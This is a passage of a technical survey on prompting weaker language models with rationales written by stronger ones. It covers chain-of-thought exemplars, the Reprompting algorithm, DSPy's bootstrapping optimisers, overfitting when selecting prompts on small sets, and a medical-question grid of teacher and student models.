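# Prompting a weaker language model with explanations written by a stronger one: methods and effects on reliability

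## What it means to teach a model through worked examples in its prompt

In-context teaching uses one language model to improve the answers of another without retraining either. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Users steer it with a prompt, the text it receives before it answers. A strong model, called the teacher, explains a handful of example problems once. Every prompt to a weaker or cheaper model, called the student, then includes these explained examples along with the new question.

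The method relies on in-context learning. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Yet a model given a few solved questions in its prompt will often handle the next question in the same way, as if it had learned the task. Prompting with a few solved examples is called few-shot prompting, and prompting with none is called zero-shot. *Large Language Models are In-context Teachers for Knowledge Reasoning* (Zhao, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses "in-context teaching" for any set-up where a teacher, human or machine, writes the reasoning in those examples. The paper excludes set-ups where the teacher comments on the question being tested, because a student with that help may have learned nothing it could apply elsewhere.

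### Exemplars and chains of thought

A solved example can contain just a question and its answer, or it can show the working too. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the working can matter. In one of its examples, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. An ordinary few-shot prompt gives only the answer, 11, while the paper's version first explains that 2 cans of 3 make 6, and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model was then given a new problem, in which a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It answered 27 after the answer-only example, but when the example included the working, it wrote out the subtraction and addition and got the correct answer, 9.

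The written steps are called a rationale, or chain of thought. A question, its rationale and its answer together make an exemplar. Wei and colleagues wrote eight exemplars by hand and used them for nearly all their arithmetic tests. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, accuracy more than doubled for the largest models they tried. In two control conditions, one with a row of dots in place of the reasoning and one with the reasoning after the answer, the models did about as well as with no reasoning at all. So the steps seem to help because the model writes its own steps first and can then base its answer on them.

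Small models of that time gained nothing and produced fluent but illogical chains of thought. Wei and colleagues saw improvement only at around 100 billion parameters (the weights whose number is the usual measure of a model's size). That threshold no longer holds. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) repeated such tests on newer models and found that a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters already solved maths problems best with no worked examples. Examples still helped a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and some older 7-billion-parameter models. A student model therefore has to be good enough to follow a worked example but not so good that it doesn't need one, and many more models are now too good to benefit than in 2022.

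### In the prompt or in the weights

The more established way to pass reasoning from a large model to a small one is to train the small one on the large one's reasoning, which is called fine-tuning distillation. In an early example, *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) had a 175-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3 solve questions step by step, discarded every solution with a wrong final answer, and trained much smaller models on the rest. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, their 6.7-billion-parameter student scored 5% when simply told to reason, 10% with worked examples in its prompt, and 33% after training. Training on 64 different step-by-step solutions per question raised the score to 53%. The comparison is slightly uneven because people wrote the examples in the prompt, while the teacher model wrote the training solutions.

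In *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, Li, Hessel and colleagues (2023) used an even smaller student, with 1.3 billion parameters, and about 30 GPT-3 rationales per question. On a five-option test of common sense, prompting the student with rationales gave 17.9% accuracy, below the 20% expected from guessing. Training it on rationales raised accuracy to 67.0%, but training on the answers alone gave 63.0%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the rationales. They helped far more on QuaRel, a set of questions about physical relations such as friction, where training with rationales gave 83.8%, compared with 59.0% for answers alone.

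In-context teaching needs only a few rationales, whereas training needs hundreds or thousands. It also works on a model that the user can reach only through a company's interface, and deleting the exemplars from the prompt undoes it. But the student must reread the exemplars with every question, which takes extra computation, and the prompt has room for a limited number of them. *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025), which puts a teacher's recorded reasoning in front of a frozen student, presents the method as an in-context variant of reasoning distillation. Training can also follow in-context teaching. In context distillation, as used in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a student trains to match a model that has helpful material in its prompt, until the student no longer needs that material.

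### The procedure and its notation

Details differ from one experiment to the next, but the steps are mostly these:

1. Choose example questions with known answers, usually from the part of a dataset meant for training.
2. Have the teacher write a rationale for each.
3. Discard rationales that fail some check.
4. Settle on a fixed set of exemplars, or keep a larger pool and retrieve the most similar ones for each new question.
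5. Place the exemplars in the student's prompt, ahead of the new question.
6. Score the student on held-out questions, meaning questions that appear nowhere among the exemplars.

Write xᵢ for an example question, yᵢ for its answer and rᵢ for the rationale. The teacher T produces

rᵢ ~ T(r | xᵢ, yᵢ)

where the sign ~ means "sampled from" and the bar means "given". Sampling is the right word, since a model usually chooses its words with some randomness and a second request can bring a different rationale. With k exemplars in the prompt and a new question x, the student S produces a rationale and an answer of its own:

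(r, y) ~ S(r, y | x₁, r₁, y₁, …, xₖ, rₖ, yₖ, x)

The second line does not include the teacher, so the teacher's contributions and errors can enter only through the text of r₁ to rₖ.

Repeated question templates complicate the last step of the procedure. Ho and colleagues found that many datasets contain groups of questions built on one template, with only names and numbers changed, so a random split puts near-copies of the test questions among the examples. When they re-ran part of their work with whole templates held out, their trained student models kept a meaningful share of their ability.

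### One exemplar in full

Arithmetic in base 9 is a good illustration because the method is simple, but a student model that calculates in base 10 as usual gets it wrong. The worked example below follows one in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2024), which then adds bad steps to it.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
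| Question, xᵢ | In base 9, what is 86 + 57? |
| Rationale, rᵢ | Base 9 has the digits 0 to 8. In the right-hand column, 6 + 7 makes thirteen, which is one nine and 4 over: write 4, carry 1. In the next column, 8 + 5 + 1 makes fourteen, which is one nine and 5 over: write 5, carry 1. The last carry becomes the leading digit. |
| Answer, yᵢ | 154 |

Converting to base 10 confirms it. In base 9, 86 stands for 8 × 9 + 6 = 78 and 57 stands for 52. Their sum is 130, and 154 stands for 81 + 45 + 4 = 130.

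The student then gets a new question, 62 + 58 in base 9. If it follows the pattern, it adds 2 and 8 to get ten, which is one nine and 1 left over, so it writes 1 and carries 1. Then it adds 6, 5 and the carried 1 to get twelve, which is one nine and 3 left over, so it writes 3 and carries 1, giving 131. A student that ignores the base will answer 120. If the exemplar gave only the answer, 86 + 57 = 154, the student would have to work out why it was correct.

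### Explaining a known answer, or solving and checking

In the notation above, the teacher sees the answer before it writes the rationale. It could instead solve the question unaided, sampling a rationale and an answer from T(r, y | xᵢ), and the experimenter would keep the rationale only if y matches yᵢ. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used both methods to train a model on its own reasoning. The model first tried every problem, and where it failed, they showed it the right answer and asked for a rationale again.

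An advantage of solving and checking is that the reasoning could at least have produced the answer without help. But the check is weaker when the right answer is easier to reach by accident. A guess on a five-option question passes one time in five, and Zelikman and colleagues note that crude word association can raise this to about 30%. Ho and colleagues read the teacher's solutions to a multiple-choice test about dates and found faulty reasoning in 27.6% of those with the right answer.

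Free-form answers are harder to guess, and checking the final answer works well on easy problems. Wei and colleagues read 50 right answers to grade-school problems and found only two with bad reasoning behind them. The check is less reliable on competition mathematics. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models (models trained to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer). Mathematics graduate students judged 49.6% of the 117 solutions with the right answer to be sound, and none of the 13 that solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The graders were strict and failed any solution that guessed a general result from a pattern in small cases, even if the guess was right. That standard seems right for text meant to teach a method.

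Some flaws in worked solutions are obvious. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a solution that sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and on the next line states the correct answer, x = 73. Other errors don't affect the result. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports that only 14.4% of faulty steps in the long reasoning of recent models lead to a wrong final answer, and most of the rest are in approaches the model abandoned. Checking only the final answer misses both kinds of flaw, so the student reads them if the solution becomes an exemplar.

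Checking also tends to skew the selection toward easier questions, because it removes those the teacher gets wrong. Li and colleagues discarded between 34% and 45% of their teacher's samples this way, depending on the dataset.

Showing the teacher the answer solves that problem, since every question can then get a rationale. The danger is that the teacher may fit its reasoning to the answer. Zelikman and colleagues give an example in which a man is waiting for his wife to arrive from France, and the question is where he might be. The marked answer is a train station. The model generated a rationale that people wait for flights at an airport, and therefore the answer is a train station.

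If a model is given a wrong answer to explain, it may change its reasoning to fit that answer. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) deliberately supplied wrong answers to imitate the errors of human pupils. In one case, the model correctly derived 18, then changed the calculation to reach the 36 it had been told to explain. A mislabelled question in a dataset could have the same effect unintentionally.

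Asking the model to behave as if it had not seen the answer does not work well. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that such instructions reduce the overlap in wording but tie the course of the reasoning more closely to the answer, since the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. Seeing the answer also does not reliably improve reasoning. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, tested four recent models with and without the answer. In 11 of 12 comparisons, having the answer made no significant difference to how well a model spotted faulty steps. The quality scores of the models' own rationales rose for all four models on only one of four datasets.

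Zhao and colleagues have the teacher explain known answers, and they keep an explanation only if a model that reads it arrives at the given answer. This removes explanations that lead to a wrong answer, but the test is easy to pass. In their work, 98.3% of the explanations by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, passed, and an explanation that only states the answer would pass too.

How much the remaining flaws in rationales matter may depend on whether the rationales are used for training or in a prompt. In Ho and colleagues' test with dates, a student model trained on 170 rationales filtered by answer scored 60.4%, while one trained on the 123 that survived a human reading scored 55.0%. When both sets had 123 rationales, the human-checked set did better, 55.0% to 50.5%. This suggests that in training, quantity can make up for some bad reasoning. A prompt with five exemplars has too few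 to compensate in this way, but a person can read all five in a few minutes.

### Four kinds of reliability

Higher accuracy in an experiment does not establish that the student has become more reliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a study of 15 models, found that two years of rapid gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Much more accurate models still gave different results from run to run and had trouble when someone rephrased the task. Four properties matter for in-context teaching, and the base-9 student can illustrate them.

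- Accuracy is the share of new questions it gets right.
- Robustness is how well that share holds up when the questions differ from the exemplars or try to mislead, for instance when the sum is in base 11 or the question carries a stray remark about base 10.
- Consistency is whether it gives the same answer when it meets the same question repeatedly. A student that says 120 every time is perfectly consistent and always wrong.
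- Faithfulness is how far the working it writes reflects what actually produced its answer.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes robustness from consistency in much the same way, and adds predictability, which is whether a system is right when it is confident. Faithfulness is the hardest of the four to measure, and exemplars may make it harder, since a student can imitate the form of a good rationale without using it. One test is to alter a carry in the student's working and let it continue. If the answer stays the same, the student probably wasn't using the working. Zhao and colleagues use the word faithfulness in a narrower sense for their filter. An explanation can lead a reader to the right answer and still contain nothing true about how the model reached it.

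### What a fair test compares

A student's score with teacher-written exemplars means little without a baseline, and the simplest baseline, its score with no exemplars, is easy to measure wrongly. Cheng and colleagues found that common scoring software took the last number in a model's output as its answer. Models without exemplars had often put the answer elsewhere, inside a box as instructed, so the software marked correct answers wrong. Once they corrected this on GSM8K, prompting without exemplars scored higher than few-shot prompting, whose exemplars had mainly helped by showing the expected format. Some early gains credited to exemplars may be partly due to this scoring error.

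A second baseline keeps the example questions and answers but removes the rationales, so any difference in results comes from them. Earlier work on classification found that examples help almost as much when their labels are wrong, which raises the question of whether their content matters. *Can LLMs Learn by Teaching for Better Reasoning?* (2024) argues that rationales differ in that student models do follow the logic of a detailed one, provided the example problem resembles the new one.

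Comparing a model's rationales with human-written ones shows whether the model can replace an expert, which matters most in fields like medicine where experts are expensive. But one set of human rationales is a weak baseline. When three members of Wei and colleagues' team wrote rationales for the same questions, accuracy varied with the writer, though every set beat the prompt without rationales. Wei and colleagues also cite an earlier result in which reordering the exemplars changed GPT-3's accuracy on a sentiment classification task from 54.3% to 93.4%.

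The most direct way to test the value of a strong teacher is to compare its rationales with self-explanations, which the student writes for itself. If both work equally well, the student needed worked examples but not the stronger model. Zhao and colleagues ran all of these baselines and used the same example questions and answers for every few-shot condition within a trial, so these conditions differed only in their rationales.

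## ChatGPT's first solutions, selected by what works for InstructGPT

A teacher can explain a problem correctly but use a method that a particular student can't follow. One solution is to keep only the explanations that lead the student to right answers. *Reprompting* (Xu, Banburski-Fahey and Jojic, 2024) turns this idea into an algorithm that needs questions and answers but no human-written rationales. In one version, ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) was the teacher and InstructGPT (text-davinci-003), another OpenAI model, was the student. ChatGPT did better on most of the tasks, and running the whole algorithm cost about $80 with ChatGPT and $800 with InstructGPT.

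### How Reprompting works

For each task, Xu and colleagues took 20 training problems with known answers. They kept these apart from the test benchmark, except in a task called Penguins in a Table, where too few other problems existed and 17 of the 20 came from the benchmark itself. The algorithm then goes through these steps:

1. ChatGPT solves each problem step by step, without exemplars. The algorithm stores a solution if its answer is right. If the answer is wrong, it rejects the solution with probability 0.99, and that problem has no stored solution for the time being.
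2. The algorithm picks one problem at random, together with the stored solutions to K = 5 other problems. InstructGPT gets these five as exemplars and solves the picked problem.
3. If InstructGPT's answer is right, its solution replaces the stored one. If the answer is wrong, this happens only one time in 100.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat up to 20,000 times, or until average accuracy on the training problems has not risen for 1,000 rounds.
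5. The algorithm tries each surviving solution as the only exemplar in a prompt. The five that give the highest accuracy on the training problems become the final prompt.

This is an adaptation of Gibbs sampling, a statistical method for drawing a combination of many things that have to fit together. Suppose we want to generate a realistic weather map of 20 towns, where neighbouring towns tend to have similar weather. It is hard to draw all 20 at once, but easy to draw the weather in one town if the other 19 are already on the map. So the method starts with a rough guess and repeatedly redraws one town given the others. After enough rounds, the whole map looks realistic. In Reprompting, solutions take the place of towns, and they fit together if any five of them lead the model to the right answer on another problem.

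In the notation of the previous section, an exact Gibbs step would redraw the rationale for problem j from

p(rⱼ | all other rationales, xⱼ, yⱼ)

Xu and colleagues simplify this in two ways. They use five random exemplars instead of all the others. They also replace a calculation with a trial. The exact method would weigh each candidate rationale by the probability that the model gives the right answer after it, but companies often don't disclose such probabilities. The algorithm therefore lets the student S write a rationale and an answer,

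(r, y) ~ S(r, y | five random exemplars, xⱼ)

and keeps r if y = yⱼ.

During the run, a stored solution spreads if InstructGPT copies its method and gets other problems right, because the algorithm then stores those new solutions too. The algorithm doesn't directly score how useful a solution is as an example. Xu and colleagues compare this process to evolution. The process should also make the check on final answers harder to pass by luck, since a lucky guess contains no method that would help with the next problem.

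A full run makes about a thousand attempts at each of the 20 problems, so InstructGPT has probably rewritten every stored solution by the end. The final exemplars are therefore close to self-explanations, although they developed from ChatGPT's first solutions.

### Results on five tasks

The main tests used five tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems that were difficult for language models in 2022. The table shows percent accuracy on the test questions after a run of Reprompting. "Alone" means that one model wrote both the first solutions and all later ones.

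| Task | InstructGPT alone | InstructGPT, started by ChatGPT | ChatGPT alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical Deduction | 53.7 | 60.0 | 66.3 |
| Geometric Shapes | 40.8 | 64.4 | 72.8 |
| Object Counting | 42.8 | 99.6 | 97.2 |
| Penguins in a Table | 78.1 | 82.9 | 85.6 |
| Temporal Sequences | 28.4 | 99.2 | 93.2 |
| Average | 48.8 | 81.2 | 83.0 |

The first two columns compare exemplars that began as self-explanations with exemplars that began as a teacher's explanations. Starting with the teacher's explanations raised InstructGPT's average by 32 points, almost to ChatGPT's level and well above the 70.1% that ChatGPT averaged with human-written rationales. But nearly four-fifths of the improvement came from Object Counting and Temporal Sequences, while Logical Deduction and Penguins in a Table gained only about 5 or 6 points each.

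Xu and colleagues' explanation is that InstructGPT could follow, combine and improve solutions, but could not come up with a wide enough range of its own. In Temporal Sequences, for example, the questions describe parts of a person's day and ask when that person could have done something else. The successful method is to sort the known time intervals, insert the missing one, and answer with that. InstructGPT used this method almost without error once it was in the prompt, but evidently didn't find it in its own run, which ended at 28.4%.

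The explanation is plausible, but it is based on reading examples side by side rather than measuring variety. ChatGPT's first solutions may also have been correct more often, which would have given InstructGPT more exemplars to start from.

Xu and colleagues also ran ChatGPT alone on 15 further tasks. Across all 20, Reprompting beat human-written rationales by 9.4 points on average. It did worse, for example, on the prealgebra part of MATH, a dataset of competition problems, where it scored 43.8% against 54.0% for the human-written rationales.

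### How strict the filter should be

To test which parts of the algorithm matter, Xu and colleagues changed one at a time on three of the tasks. The standard version's scores match those of ChatGPT alone, so this tested the algorithm without a separate teacher. The standard version averaged 85.6%. The average fell to 61.0% when the algorithm rejected no wrong answers and to 77.8% when it rejected all of them. A version that could not combine several earlier solutions scored 80.2%.

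The filter is clearly useful, since the score on Object Counting dropped from 97.2% to 52.0% without it. The case for letting a few wrong solutions through is weaker. It depends mostly on Temporal Sequences, where rejecting every wrong solution lowered the score by 19 points, while doing so did not lower the score on Object Counting. Few wrong solutions get through anyway. If the model got half its attempts wrong, a run of 20,000 rounds would let in about 100 of them.

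One example shows how a wrong solution can help. In Logical Deduction, the task is to put objects in order from a list of clues. ChatGPT first moved the clues that give an exact position ahead of those that compare two objects, but then made a mistake and got the order wrong. Given this solution as an exemplar, the weaker model rearranged the clues of a second problem in the same way and tried another way of using them, again with errors. This second solution then served as the exemplar for a third problem, which the model solved correctly. The rearrangement was the useful part, and the model copied it despite the errors around it. In later experiments, researchers insert errors on purpose to test the limits of this tolerance.

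Xu and colleagues adapted Auto-CoT, an earlier method, by having ChatGPT solve the training problems once and then prompting with the solutions that worked best as single exemplars. This averaged 72.2% on the five tasks, compared with 83.0% for Reprompting. Choosing the best of ChatGPT's first attempts gained only 2 points over human-written rationales, and Reprompting's later rounds added another 11.

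### Prompts tuned for one model and used on another

If selection adapts exemplars to a student, they should work less well for other models. Xu and colleagues tried the best prompt for each task on both models. The two models scored within about 3 points of each other on three tasks, but the gap was large on the other two. With the same Temporal Sequences prompt, InstructGPT scored 99.2% and ChatGPT only 81.6%, because ChatGPT sometimes skipped the line that inserts the missing time interval. On Geometric Shapes, ChatGPT scored 72.8% with the prompt tuned for it, while InstructGPT scored 53.6% with that prompt.

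These are drops of 18 and 19 points, but they compare two different models, and one may be worse at the task. Comparing two prompts on the same model is fairer, and there the prompt selected for the other model scored 11 to 12 points lower on each of the two tasks.

The same test shows how well ordinary in-context teaching would have worked, where ChatGPT writes the finished exemplars and InstructGPT only reads them. These scores are available for the three tasks where ChatGPT's prompt was best.

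| Task | InstructGPT with exemplars tuned for ChatGPT | InstructGPT with exemplars tuned for itself, started by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Logical Deduction | 65.9 | 60.0 |
| Geometric Shapes | 53.6 | 64.4 |
| Penguins in a Table | 82.2 | 82.9 |

Selecting exemplars by InstructGPT's results helped a lot on one task, made no real difference on another and hurt performance on the third. Both kinds of exemplar beat InstructGPT alone on all three tasks. In this small sample, having a teacher helped more consistently than fitting the exemplars to the student.

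Later tests of transfer between models also had mixed results, and most of them used instructions rather than exemplars. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) covers 49 pairings in which one model solved chess puzzles with a prompt tuned for another. Accuracy rose in 31 and fell in 16. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned for DeepSeek-V3 usually still helped Llama-3.3 and GPT-4.1, though generally less, and a few made results worse. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports an average change of −1.4% from using another model's prompt.

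The most favourable result comes from *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), which uses exemplars. Few-shot prompts shortened for one model usually worked on others too, but one prompt shortened for a Qwen model failed on all five other models. A borrowed prompt is often useful, but it needs retesting when the student model changes.

### Grading an explanation by its reader's exam

*Can LLMs Learn by Teaching for Better Reasoning?* also judges explanations by the student's results, but the aim is to improve the teacher's answers. The teacher solves a maths problem 256 times. Each solution in turn goes into the student's prompt as an exemplar, after four standard ones. The student then answers three variants of the problem with different numbers, three times each. The solution's score is the share of these nine answers that are right. Many of the 256 solutions reach the same final answer, so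 the method adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

On 181 problems from MATH, GPT-4o got 87.84% right in a single attempt. Self-consistency, a majority vote over its 256 solutions per problem, raised this to 91.71%. Using exam scores from the weaker GPT-4o mini gave 96.69%, and using scores from the much smaller LLaMA3-8B gave 95.03%. With only 24 solutions per problem, exam scores from GPT-4o mini still gave 94.36%. Weak students can thus provide useful information about a strong teacher's reasoning.

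The comparison with voting makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the exam uses the correct answers to three near-copies of the question, which someone with a new problem rarely has. When the exam instead used the two most similar problems from the training set, the method helped only where a close match existed.

The scores depend on the quality of the reasoning, not just the final answer. One problem asks for the smallest number that is 2 more than a multiple of 3 and has the same last digit as a number 4 more than a multiple of 5. The answer is 14. One of the teacher's solutions correctly worked out that the last digit must be 4 or 9, but then mistakenly answered 5. Another got the last digit wrong and answered 4. Checking only the final answers would reject both solutions, but the first scored higher in the exam.

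In programming tasks, students copied bad methods as readily as good ones. If the teacher's program was correct but slow, the student's program was slow in the same way. The exam is informative because of this copying, which worked best between models of the same family. LLaMA3-8B, for instance, did not always follow GPT-3.5's approach. This is a reason to try more pairings of teacher and student, as the medical experiments in the next section do.

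### The teacher option in DSPy

Developers can use a separate teacher through DSPy, an open-source library for building programs out of calls to language models. Its tool BootstrapFewShot has the teacher attempt each training example and checks the result with the developer's scoring function. By default, the tool puts up to four successful attempts into the student's prompt as exemplars, which DSPy calls demonstrations, and adds plain questions with answers for a total of at most 16. Before each attempt, it removes that example from the teacher's prompt so that the teacher can't copy the answer.

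By default, the teacher is a copy of the student, so the demonstrations are self-explanations. DSPy's *BootstrapFewShot family*, the library's current guide to these tools, calls a stronger teacher the "standard upgrade path" when a model's own demonstrations no longer bring improvement.

BootstrapFewShot, however, checks only that the teacher succeeded. A second tool, BootstrapFewShotWithRandomSearch, uses the student's results. It builds 16 different sets of demonstrations and adds three simple baselines, including a prompt with no demonstrations. It then runs the student with each and keeps the one that scores highest. Unlike Reprompting, it scores whole sets and doesn't develop the best ones further.

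The default settings can mislead developers who have little data. Unless the developer supplies separate validation examples, the tool scores each set of demonstrations on the same examples it used to build the set. A comment in the DSPy source code flags this: "TODO: FIXME: Note this choice." With 20 training examples and up to 16 demonstrations, the prompt could already contain the answers to 16 of the 20 test questions. The prompt without demonstrations would then almost certainly score lower, even if it were the best one for new questions.

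DSPy's general guide to its optimisers recommends BootstrapFewShot for around 10 examples and the random search for 50 or more. For MIPROv2, a more elaborate optimiser that also writes instructions, it suggests at least 200 examples "to prevent overfitting", where the prompt fits peculiarities of the examples instead of the task.

### What success on 20 problems can establish

Choosing exemplars by how well the student performs with them does improve accuracy on average. Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Teach Better or Show Smarter?* on BIG-Bench Hard with Google's PaLM 2, which wrote its own exemplars. Accuracy on new questions was 60.3% without exemplars and 66.9% with three of the model's correct solutions, chosen at random. Trying 32 random sets of three and keeping the one that scored best on validation questions gave 71.2%. Picking the exemplars most similar to each new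 question did no better than picking at random.

A score on 20 problems is a rough measure. If a prompt's true accuracy is 70%, its score on 20 questions will typically be off by about 10 points. Someone who tries many prompts and keeps the one with the best score will therefore tend to pick one whose score was raised by luck. With 16 such prompts and independent errors, the best score would be about 18 points above the true accuracy on average. The real gap would be smaller, because the prompts are all tested on the same questions and their errors overlap.

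Experiments find overstatements of a similar size. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and kept each rewrite that scored better than the last. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new questions when they used 16 questions for selection, and 1 to 5 points higher when they used 256.

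Hu and Tang also tested DSPy's MIPROv2. On question classification, selecting with 16 examples improved accuracy on new questions by 5.8 points, and selecting with 256 improved it by 11.4. On bank customer queries, selecting with 16 examples produced prompts 1.6 points worse than the starting prompt, even though MIPROv2's own scores implied a 5-point gain.

Good and bad prompts can also score the same on a small set of questions. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 questions right, then differed by more than 8 points on 120 new questions.

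Xu and colleagues measured Reprompting's results on separate test questions, with the possible exception of Penguins in a Table, so none of this means that the results are inflated. But 20 problems aren't enough to show that the final prompt was the best one available, or to predict how well it will do. Exemplars may also be less prone to overfitting than instructions, which Hu and Tang studied. In every comparison they made, Wan and colleagues found a smaller gap between validation and test accuracy for selected exemplars than for optimised instructions. This may be because an exemplar is a solution to one particular problem, so it has less room for rules that happen to suit the other 19.

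A simple precaution is to set some questions aside and use them only once, after selection. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last prompts on 64 unused questions removed the average overstatement, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

More data would not solve every problem, because an explanation that helps the student succeed can still contain false steps, as the Logical Deduction example shows. A rationale's effect on the answer is also an incomplete guide to whether it suits a student. *Context-CoT* (2026) describes choosing rationales for a small Qwen model by how much each one helped it predict the right answer. This beat the unaided model, but a rule that also favoured rationales with evenly spread difficulty did better still.

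The method also optimises only what it measures, which for Xu and colleagues was accuracy on one kind of question. They reported accuracy on more questions of the same kind, so their results don't show whether the student became more robust or more consistent. The method also needs known answers; without them, as with essays or advice, another model has to judge the student's work. *Can LLMs Learn by Teaching for Better Reasoning?* warns that students may then most readily accept explanations that match their own or the teacher's biases, rather than those closest to the truth.

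## Five models teaching one another to answer medical questions

The Reprompting experiments paired only two models, and the student rewrote the teacher's solutions. Zhao and colleagues compared more teachers in a simpler set-up. Five language models and human experts each explained example questions from medical exams. Each of the five models then answered new questions with each set of explanations in its prompt.

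The five models, all long superseded, were Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B from Meta, Mistral-7B from Mistral, Phi3-mini from Microsoft, and GPT-3.5. "7B" and "13B" mean 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Phi3-mini has 3.8 billion. The teachers saw the correct answers and had to "explain how to reach this answer". Every prompt contained five exemplars.

### GPT-3.5 as its own teacher

Zhao and colleagues call their basic method Self-Explain, because the exemplars are self-explanations. They first tested it with GPT-3.5 on two sets of medical exam questions, MedMCQA and MedQA, and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether Cape Town is south of the Equator. The table shows percent accuracy.

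| Prompt | MedMCQA | MedQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplars without rationales | 51.7 | 52.1 | 46.8 |
| No exemplars, "think step by step" | 51.1 | 54.4 | 45.6 |
| Own solutions, written without seeing the answer | 52.5 | 55.2 | 52.7 |
| Human rationales | 53.1 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| Self-Explain | 53.2 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
| Self-Explain, one of five explanations | 56.6 | 59.6 | 59.7 |

Self-explanations beat human rationales by about 2 points on two datasets and tied on the third. They also beat the model's own unaided solutions on all three, which suggests that explaining a known answer works better than solving the question from scratch, at least for questions that depend on knowledge.

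In the last row, GPT-3.5 explained each answer in five ways, and the prompt used one of the five at random. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a single explanation can be too specific to its question. But the student still saw only one explanation per exemplar, so the request for five may have helped by changing how GPT-3.5 wrote them. Some explanations printed in the paper begin by naming a method that a student could reuse on other questions, such as looking at a map or understanding how a drug works.

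The human rationales were a weak standard, and a physician trying to teach would probably write more useful ones. One rationale that Zhao and colleagues print, for a question about shock, consists of the answer and a textbook reference. In another, the writer mentions consulting Wikipedia and then states a single fact about a chest muscle.

Two of the printed self-explanations belong to other questions. For example, the explanation under a question about a marathon runner with rib pain discusses which antibiotics are safe in pregnancy. The mix-up may have occurred only in preparing the appendix. If it was also in the prompts, GPT-3.5 improved even though some of its exemplars made no sense.

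### The grid of teachers and students

The next table shows percent accuracy for every pairing. Each row is a student, each column is a source of rationales, and bold marks a student's accuracy with its own rationales.

| Student | None | Humans | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | Mistral-7B | Phi3-mini | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.4 | 27.3 | **30.6** | 30.2 | 25.1 | 18.7 | 18.1 |
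| Llama2-13B | 31.1 | 31.4 | 32.2 | **35.5** | 34.7 | 35.1 | 34.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.8 | 38.2 | 40.8 | 41.1 | **44.2** | 40.7 | 43.1 |
| Phi3-mini | 49.5 | 53.3 | 49.1 | 55.3 | 54.4 | **57.1** | 57.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 41.1 | 55.6 | 51.2 | 56.9 | 53.5 | 57.1 | **57.5** |

Four of the five students did best with their own rationales, and Phi3-mini did best with GPT-3.5's. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a student is often its own best teacher, but the margins are very small. Of the four, Mistral-7B did 1.1 points better with its own rationales than with the next best, and the other three did 0.4 points better. On a test with 1,000 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Changing the wording of the request for explanations made a larger difference than these margins, with GPT-3.5's MedQA scores ranging from 58.1% to 59.6% across four versions. It is safer to conclude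 that a student's own rationales were about as good as the best alternative.

A stronger teacher brought little or no benefit. Llama2-13B and Mistral-7B scored about a point lower with GPT-3.5's explanations than with their own, and Phi3-mini scored 0.6 points higher. A weak model could also teach a strong one. Llama2-13B never got more than 35.5% of the questions right, yet its explanations brought GPT-3.5 to 56.9%, almost the same score as GPT-3.5 reached with its own. The teachers already had the answers and only had to justify them, which is easier than finding them.

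Only Llama2-7B showed a large difference. It scored 30.6% with its own rationales, 28.4% with none and 18.1% with GPT-3.5's. The MedQA questions printed in the paper have four options, so random guessing would give about 25%. The lower score suggests that Llama2-7B often failed to give a usable answer, perhaps because it stopped following the answer format, but the paper doesn't separate wrong answers from missing ones.

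In 14 of the 20 pairings of two different models, the student model did better with the teacher model's rationales than with those written by human experts.

### Two baselines for the same student

GPT-3.5 scores 52.1% without rationales in the first table but 41.1% in the grid. The first figure is for MedQA. The paper doesn't name the grid's dataset, but it must also be MedQA, because GPT-3.5's scores with human rationales (55.6%) and with its own (57.5%) are identical in both tables, and no other dataset in the first table has a baseline of 41.1%. The first table's baseline used exemplars without rationales. Zhao and colleagues give the grid's baseline the same label and don't explain why its score is lower. It may have had no exemplars at all.

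The choice of baseline changes the apparent benefit considerably. With a baseline of 41.1%, GPT-3.5's own rationales raised its accuracy by 16.4 points, and every teacher's rationales raised it by at least 10. With a baseline of 52.1%, its own rationales added 5.4 points, and Llama2-7B's lowered the score slightly. The baselines of the other four students appear only in the grid, so they might be too low as well. Comparisons between teachers don't depend on the baseline.

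### The encoding specificity hypothesis

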